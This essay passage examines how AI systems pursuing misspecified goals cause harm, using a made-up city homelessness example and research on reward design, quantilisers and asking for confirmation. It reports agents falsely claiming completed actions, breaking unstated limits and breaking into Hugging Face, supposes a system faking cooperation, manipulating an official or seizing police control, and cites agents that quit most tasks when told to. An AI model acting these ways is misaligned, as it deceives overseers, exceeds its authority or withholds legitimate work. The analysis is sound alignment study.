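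Small error rates also add up over years. Suppose a city's agent always had complete instructions and made 1,000 decisions a year, each as likely to break a limit as a run in Huang and colleagues' study. It would break about 13 limits a year. (The number of decisions is made up, and the rate might not carry over.) The city might hear about few of these violations. In Lia and Dipta's study, agents claimed a success or an action that had not happened in 27.4% of runs without the distractions and 61.4% of runs with them.

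The experiments also differ from running a city in ways that make them a poor reason to expect the worst. A goal that takes years leaves time for questions, and a city has auditors, courts and newspapers, which a test computer lacks. Jones and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also searched specifically for gaps that agents would miss. A current model would very probably recognise the problem with jailing 800 people to improve a statistic, which is more obvious than the problem with emptying a file after copying it. The agents did harm mostly by taking the shortest route to a finished job, not by comparing millions of plans and choosing a terrible one, and they had neither the time nor the means to take over a police force. The results are therefore evidence about the fifth premise, but much weaker evidence about the dangers of powerful search or open-ended goals.

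Based on these studies, we would expect the mistakes of today's agents, if a city used one, to be mostly easy to miss. An official might ask an agent to clear old entries from the waiting list for shelter beds. Without a rule about which entries count as old, it could remove everyone who had not answered a recent phone call, including people whose phones had been stolen or had run out of credit. The list would be shorter, as the official had asked, but those people would still be waiting for a bed, unaware that they had been removed.

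## Ways to narrow a goal or limit how hard it is pursued

The official who asked an agent to clear old entries from the shelter waiting list could have prevented the mistake by adding a sentence that said which entries counted as old. Most gaps in an instruction look that easy to close once someone has noticed them. The sixth premise of the argument for danger is that people cannot notice and close them all in advance. That may be true without leading to disaster, because a system could close some gaps later with human help, and designers could limit the damage from the rest. But every remedy makes the system less useful in some way, and several work badly for a goal like reducing homelessness.

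### More precise instructions

The mayor could replace "reduce homelessness in this city" with a more specific goal: "By 1 January 2030, find permanent homes for 300 of the people who are homeless in this city today. Stay within the housing budget. Do not arrest anyone or send anyone out of town." The number and the date give the system a stopping point. Counting particular people, rather than everyone within the city limits, removes the reward for moving people elsewhere.

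This kind of detail makes a big difference with today's agents. In Huang and colleagues' tests, agents nearly always respected limits they had been told about but rarely respected unstated ones.

The longer instruction still has gaps. Many people are homeless for only a few weeks, so the system could house 300 people who were about to find a home anyway. If the mayor added that the people housed must have been homeless for a year, the system might choose the 300 with the fewest health problems. Precision also prevents some good results. The system has no reason to house a 301st person, and the ban on sending people out of town would stop it from reuniting a willing teenager with his parents in the next county.

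Prohibitions also have the weakness that Bostrom's smile example illustrated. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called it the "nearest unblocked strategy", because the system may next choose a very similar plan that the ban just fails to cover. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives the example of an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish, but as it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug they can name, so it looks for a new one. Once they have forbidden it to drug people at all, it plans to pay humans to do so, and then to run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. Eventually the AI is too capable for the programmers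 to change it against its will, and it discovers that it could alter people's brains directly.

The same thing could happen with tickets out of town. In the made-up city with 1,000 homeless people, tickets left 600 in the city and permanent housing left 700. A longer list of plans, also made up, might look like this:

| Plan | Homeless people left in the city |
|---|---|
| Buy tickets out of town | 600 |
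| Give fuel vouchers to drivers who take people away | 610 |
| Rent beds in the next county and close the city's shelters | 630 |
| Stop handing out food within the city | 660 |
| Provide permanent housing | 700 |

If the mayor bans tickets, the system switches to fuel vouchers and scores almost as well. She would need four bans before it housed anyone, and she would probably think each one was enough when she wrote it. The first four plans all score well because the count ignores people who have left. If the count followed all 1,000 people wherever they went, all four plans would lose their advantage. Correcting the measure is therefore much more effective than banning plans one at a time, but it requires follow-up records that most of the cities offering tickets didn't keep.

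Arbital limits the problem to cases where the system is searching for anything that achieves its goal, there are too many similar plans for people to check, and the designers lack an exact definition of what they value. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because anyone can check that none of the other eight squares does the same job, but nobody could check every plan for a city this way.

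Paul Christiano replied in a comment that a system built to maximise something while avoiding a list of forbidden solutions looks "totally doomed". He therefore expects sensible people to work on designs that don't maximise an explicitly defined goal. Yudkowsky suspects that advanced systems will end up maximising something over a rich set of options anyway.

Designers could instead list what a system may do, as Arbital recommends. If the housing system may only open shelters in the city, help with rent and lease flats, it cannot hand out fuel vouchers, even if nobody has thought to forbid them. But it also cannot use any good idea that the department hasn't had, and finding such ideas was one reason to use a capable system.

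### How people complete a contract

Employers hire people without listing everything they must not do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective to an employment contract. Economists call a contract complete if it settles what should happen in every possible situation, and they have long accepted that real contracts rarely do. Their writers can't imagine every situation, some terms would cost more to draft than they are worth, and others depend on facts that no court could check. Sometimes both sides leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a court decide when they know more. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop.

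Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in an AI system's objective are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", which supports the sixth premise. But they also explain why incomplete contracts usually work. If a worker is paid for each box she carries across a room and finds a vase in her path, she walks around the vase even though her contract doesn't mention it. She knows that her employer could charge her for breaking it or dismiss her, and she would probably feel ashamed. Law and custom have in effect added a term to her contract, whereas a robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

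Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn, and that count this condemnation against those actions. They wrote before language models became widely useful, and prediction is now much easier. A current model could probably predict the outrage if a city jailed 800 people to improve a statistic. It is less clear how to ensure that the prediction always affects what the system does.

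This remedy would protect rough sleepers only as well as local opinion does. Many American cities openly offered them tickets out of town, and a system that judged opinion in those cities accurately might conclude that this was acceptable. It might also reject a good plan, such as opening a shelter in a wealthy neighbourhood, because it was unpopular. Courts can correct some of these mistakes, but usually only after somebody has suffered harm and complained.

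### Treating an objective as evidence

A system could also infer unstated limits from the circumstances in which people wrote its objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a robot should treat its objective as evidence of what its designer wants, not as a definition. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, but it never occurs to her that the robot might meet lava. A robot that takes the objective literally drives into the lava. If the robot instead knows that Alice had only grass and dirt in mind, it can reason that she would have written the same objective whether or not she minded lava. The objective therefore gives it no evidence that lava is safe, so it goes around.

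The method assumes that designers tend to choose objectives that produce good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. For each possible set of true wishes:

probability that the designer writes a given objective is proportional to e^(β × *v*)

Here *v* is how much the designer would truly value the behaviour that the objective produces in those situations, and β is larger if she is better at writing objectives. The system uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each set of wishes is, given the objective it received. If two sets of wishes call for the same behaviour in the situations the designer considered, the objective gives no reason to favour either.

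Suppose the mayor chose the count of rough sleepers as the objective when she was deciding how many shelters to open. Nobody had proposed arrests or paying people to leave, so she might have chosen that count even if she objected to both. The housing system considers three readings of her wishes: she may care only about the count, she may also object to jailing people, or she may also want people to stay in the city. The table uses the made-up results from the first section. On the second reading, each person in jail cancels out the benefit of two people off the street. On the third, people who leave the city add no benefit.

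| Plan | Only the count | Also objects to jail | Also wants people to stay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 800 | −800 | 800 | −800 |
| Payments to leave | 600 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Shelters | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| New housing | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

If a mayor asks for less homelessness without ruling out arrests, a system that chooses the plan with the best worst case across readings of the goal will open shelters rather than arrest people. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes this rule and another that compares each result with a baseline. Both favour plans whose value doesn't vary much between readings.

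In small simulated worlds, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this kind of caution worked much better than following the objective literally. In one test, two sensors whose readings had always matched began to differ, so that some places registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. The literal robot went to those places, while the cautious one found a target that registered on both sensors. In a city, the number of people on the street usually falls when more people have homes. Arrests can lower the first number without raising the second, so a cautious system would favour plans that improve both.

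The method loses the most value when a plan is new. The system can't infer how much the mayor would value a plan unlike anything she has considered, so it will tend to avoid such a plan even if it is excellent. And if the system considers enough interpretations of what she wants, every plan will be terrible under at least one of them, so it may do nothing.

Prohibitions could also mislead a system that reads objectives this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people understand language. If somebody says some of the apples are red, we usually infer that not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". By the same logic, a mayor who bans arrests and bus tickets may seem to have considered the other plans and permitted them.

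### When to ask

If the mayor is down the corridor, the system doesn't have to infer her wishes or assume the worst. It can ask. A simple rule is to ask whenever:

chance of a wrong reading × loss from acting on it > cost of the question

Suppose the system is 80% confident that it has understood her, and a mistake would be 10 times as bad as asking a question. The expected loss from acting without asking is then 0.2 × 10 = 2 times the loss from asking, so it should ask. At 90% confidence the two losses are equal. If a mistake would be 1,000 times as bad as a question, the system should ask unless it is more than 99.9% confident. Under this rule the system asks more often when more is at stake, unlike the agents in Ji and colleagues' study, which acted almost as often when a mistake would spread as when it would stay contained.

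The rule depends on the system knowing how likely it is to be wrong. If it believes it is right 95% of the time but is actually right 80% of the time, it will estimate the expected loss at 0.5 and act without asking. The system also has to ask about the things that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider whether a system's willingness to ask for help could show that it shares people's aims, but point out that a system could fake this. It could ask often about choices on which it already agreed with the mayor and stay silent about the rest.

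Some agents will stop more often if developers tell them to. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models on 144 of ToolEmu's simulated tasks, which have incomplete instructions. In one version of the test, the researchers told the agents only that they could quit. In another, the researchers told them they had to quit if they needed more information or couldn't rule out bad consequences. An automatic evaluator scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

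The bare option to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17, while the explicit instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The effect varied greatly between models:

| Model | Safety without the instruction | Safety with it | Share of tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0% |

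Quitting reduced helpfulness only a little, partly because most of the agents weren't very helpful to begin with. Claude 4 Sonnet scored about 1.05 out of 3 for helpfulness without the instruction, so its score couldn't fall far. The tasks were also chosen for their risks, and the simulator made trouble more likely. An agent that quit 72% of ordinary requests would be close to useless. Bonagiri and colleagues show that a few sentences of instruction can overcome much of an agent's tendency to press on, but they don't show that the agent would learn to stop only when it should.

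Asking also fails when the mayor has no settled view. In the made-up city with three plans, the best choice depended on how many nights in a shelter are as bad as one night outside. If the system asks, she may say two this week and four next week. If there is only a 40% chance that her answer will prevent a mistake, the expected benefit of asking in the example above falls from 2 to 0.8, which is too small to justify the question. Under the rule, the system then shouldn't ask, but its guess is no safer than before. It would do better to choose a plan that it can easily reverse, or to show her what each plan would do and let her form a preference.

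### Choosing from among the good plans

Designers can also reduce the damage from a faulty objective by having the system pursue it less hard. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design called a quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser starts with a base distribution, which gives each possible plan a probability, such as the chance that a person would choose it. It ranks the plans by expected score, keeps, for example, the top 1%, and picks one of those at random according to the original probabilities.

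Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely plans for reducing homelessness, and the one with the highest score is a disaster. A maximiser always picks it. A quantiliser that chooses at random from the best 100 plans has a 1 in 100 chance of picking it. Someone choosing at random from the whole list would have a 1 in 10,000 chance.

Taylor proved that this holds generally. If a quantiliser chooses from the top fraction *q* of plans:

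expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (1 ÷ *q*) × expected harm from the base distribution

For the top 1%, the expected harm is at most 100 times what it would be if the system drew from the whole base distribution. The designer doesn't need to know which plans are harmful or why.

A one in 100 chance of disaster is far too high for most purposes. Choosing from the top 10% would reduce the chance to one in 1,000, but the average chosen plan would be worse. The quantiliser is also unlikely to choose good plans that are rare. If one plan in 10,000 would end homelessness cheaply, a quantiliser that uses the top 1% would choose it at most one time in 100.

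The guarantee also weakens if the system makes many decisions. If each of 100 independent decisions has a one in 100 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. The risk can grow even faster when harm depends on a combination of decisions. Suppose two choices are disastrous only together, and each has a one in 10,000 chance under the base distribution. The base distribution would produce both once in 100 million times. A quantiliser that picked each once in 100 times would produce both once in 10,000 times, making the disaster 10,000 times more likely even though each choice is only 100 times more likely.

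For homelessness, finding a safe base distribution may be the hardest part. City officials have sometimes proposed giving homeless people tickets out of town, so a distribution based on officials' actual proposals, which seems a natural choice, would include those plans. If 5% of the plans are tickets, and tickets score best on the local count, they will fill the entire top 1%. The quantiliser protects against plans that people would almost never choose, but it can still select bad plans that are common in the base distribution.

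*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea in three simple simulations, each with a misleading score. In one, a robot was supposed to hop forwards but earned its score by leaning forwards. A system trained to maximise the score leaned over and fell. Quantilisers, which imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better than the maximiser at the real task in all three simulations. But imitating all the demonstrations also worked well. Compared with that, imitating only the top 1% was substantially better in the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two.

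Carey also showed that the guarantee holds if the score can greatly overrate a plan, but not if it can also underrate plans without limit. The demonstrations must also be adequate on average. These quantilisers were small programs that imitated a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations. According to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, how to train a quantiliser is an open problem.

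The same comment compares quantilisers with risk-averse systems, which give each extra unit of success less weight than the one before. In the earlier example, a system that prevented 1,000 offences a year would try to take control of the police, and so prevent 3,000, if its chance of failure was below two-thirds. If it valued the square root of the number of offences it prevented, it would try only if the chance of failure was below about 42%. Risk aversion makes such gambles less attractive, but it doesn't help if the system is confident of success.

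### How much optimisation is enough

The theorems about information suggest that a very capable system with a poor objective will do terrible harm, while a limited one may do some good. Marklund and colleagues prove the second part in a theorem they call Goldilocks' law. They start with plans that look equally good to someone who knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. Their system then chooses probabilities for these plans so as to maximise:

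λ × expected proxy reward − distance from the starting probabilities

The distance is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The optimisation pressure, λ, controls how far the system will move to get a higher score. High-scoring plans become more likely, with each plan's probability proportional to e^(λ × its score).

In a made-up case, a city has 100 plans that start out equally likely. Fifty would change nothing, and each has a score and a true value of 0. Another 49 would open shelters, and each has a score and a true value of 5. The last would arrest everyone, and it has a score of 8 but a true value of −20.

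| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of opening shelters | Chance of arrests | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 1% | 2.3 |
| 0.3 | 78% | 4% | 3.1 |
| 1 | 71% | 29% | −2.3 |
| 2 | 11% | 89% | −17.3 |

Optimizing a little for the score helps because most plans with higher scores really are better, but optimizing harder moves the system towards the one plan that scores higher without being better.

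The theorem states that, however small the designer's information budget, there is some proxy reward that fits within it and some positive λ for which the average true value is better than the starting point. It requires only that the starting plans sometimes differ in their true value. (Marklund and colleagues also assume a finite number of plans and outcomes.)

This is reassuring, but the theorem provides no way to find the right pressure or to predict the size of the improvement, which could be tiny. In the table, the score rises in every row, so a designer who looked only at the score couldn't tell when she had applied too much pressure. She would need some other way to measure true value.

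Marklund and colleagues interpret two existing limits on optimisation as versions of this idea. Developers keep a language model close to what it was before they started rewarding it, and they stop training early. Both methods limit what the system can achieve as well as the harm it can do.

### Small effects and small ambitions

A designer could also subtract points for every change the system makes to the world, including changes nobody thought to forbid. A robot with this objective would move the boxes but leave the vase alone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give cases where keeping changes small would be wrong. The boxes might contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, and nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and make their recovery less likely.

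Similarly, a city may be right to force open an empty public building on a freezing night so that people can sleep there. Housing 300 people is itself a large change, which affects leases, budgets and school places. If the penalty is too small, it won't prevent much harm, and if it is too large, the best plan is to do nothing. The penalty's effect also depends on how the designer measures change. If she counts money and buildings, arrests may look like a smaller change than new flats.

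A more radical proposal is to build only restrained systems, which never pursue scope-sensitive goals, even as a means to something else. A goal is scope-sensitive if more of the result is always better, as with maximising profit. Finding a home for each of the 300 people on a list is not scope-sensitive. A system with that goal would gain little from controlling the country's housing budget, so an error in the goal would probably do less damage. Supporters also hope that restraint would prevent any one person's values, however good, from dominating the future.

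Restrained systems can't be used for the most ambitious purposes, so companies and governments would be tempted to build unrestrained ones instead. People could also get around the restraint by dividing a goal into tasks. One restrained system could write a detailed plan for minimising crime throughout the country, and another could carry it out. Each would have a finite task, but together they would pursue the open-ended goal. Even a system with a finite goal, like the broom with its cauldron, might never stop trying to make success more certain.

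*AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, by Rohin Shah, discusses other designs, including one that uses many separate AI services, each with a short task. One service might spend an hour producing a plan. Another would then spend an hour on the next step and leave instructions for the service after it. Neither would have much reason to resist shutdown, because its work would soon be over. But a long series of such services could still carry out a harmful plan, and the notes they left for one another might become the only record of what they were trying to do.

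Shah says nobody has shown that building these systems safely is impossible, but he doesn't claim to know how to do it. A commenter on his essay objects that systems with long-term goals are efficient "for free", and that competition may push the alternatives towards behaving like them. Shah replies that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, though developers may underestimate that chance.

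### Letting people choose

The mayor could have the system propose several plans and describe their effects, then choose one herself. This would help if she hasn't yet formed a preference between shelter beds and flats, because she could look at both in detail before deciding. It would also prevent the most obvious disasters, such as jailing 800 people, because she would reject those plans when she read them.

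But she can only choose well if the list includes good plans. If the system ranks plans by the local count and shows her the top five, all five may be ways of getting people to leave town. She could ask for plans that use different methods, or for the best plan on each of several measures, so that permanent housing at least appears on the list. Even then, the people sleeping outside will have no say unless she invites them to comment.

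Some plans are also too complicated for an official to judge. Suppose a plan has 2,000 individually harmless steps. If she spent a minute on each, she could read them all in about 33 hours. But if any two steps could cause harm together, she would have to check almost two million pairs, which at a minute each would take nearly four years without a break. She could refuse any plan she didn't understand, but then she would lose the plans that only a very capable system could devise.

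The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, whose work Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply to AI, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's preferred decision in practice. The mayor has formal authority over the plans. But if the system alone can predict the plans' effects, and she approves whatever it recommends, it has most of the real authority. Repeated requests for approval probably make this worse, since Claude Code users approve nearly all the requests they receive.

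A system could also slant its descriptions to get a particular answer from the mayor. One comment on *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* suggests building a system that answers questions from its knowledge of the world without considering how its answers will affect anyone. It would have no reason to manipulate the mayor, because it wouldn't predict what she would do after reading its answer. But nobody yet knows how to build such a system reliably, and planning for a city requires predicting how people, including the mayor, will react to the plan.

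City officials can make complicated plans easier to judge by approving them in stages. The mayor might let the system lease one hotel. After three months, she would check what happened to the people who moved in before deciding on the next ten. She wouldn't have to foresee every effect, because she could observe some of them first. Working in stages takes longer, and it doesn't help with harm that appears only after the last stage or that nobody can undo.

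### What developers tell their models

AI developers have included versions of several of these remedies in the documents that describe how their models should behave. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, to pay attention to people's underlying goals and unstated standards, and to stay within the scope of what people have asked and authorised it to do. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid delays, for example by asking a question and continuing with other work in the meantime. But it should take special care before a destructive action, when stopping for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. This is close to the rule for asking, except that Claude uses judgement instead of numbers.

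Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should consider the intention behind a request and weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the burden of asking a question. Since 2025 it has included rules for agents that work with little supervision. The user and the agent should agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers the subgoals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause, how much time and money it may spend, and when it must check in. The scope should not include very broad subgoals such as acquiring as much money as possible. If the agent has a lot of autonomy, a timer or some other mechanism must stop it unless somebody gives it approval to continue.

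The instruction "reduce homelessness" would not be enough under these rules. The mayor would have to decide which side effects were acceptable before the work began, and according to the sixth premise she can't do that completely. But the system could draft the scope for her, and correcting a draft is easier than writing one. If the draft allowed the system to ask the police to clear parks, she could cross that out, even if she would never have thought to forbid it.

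The documents describe what developers want, but a model may not comply. OpenAI had published its rules on scope before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Developers and users also need limits that work even if the model doesn't comply. The city could give the housing system an account that can reserve shelter beds and pay rent up to a fixed sum, but can't send orders to the police. The system could still write to the police chief and try to persuade her, so somebody would need to read its messages.
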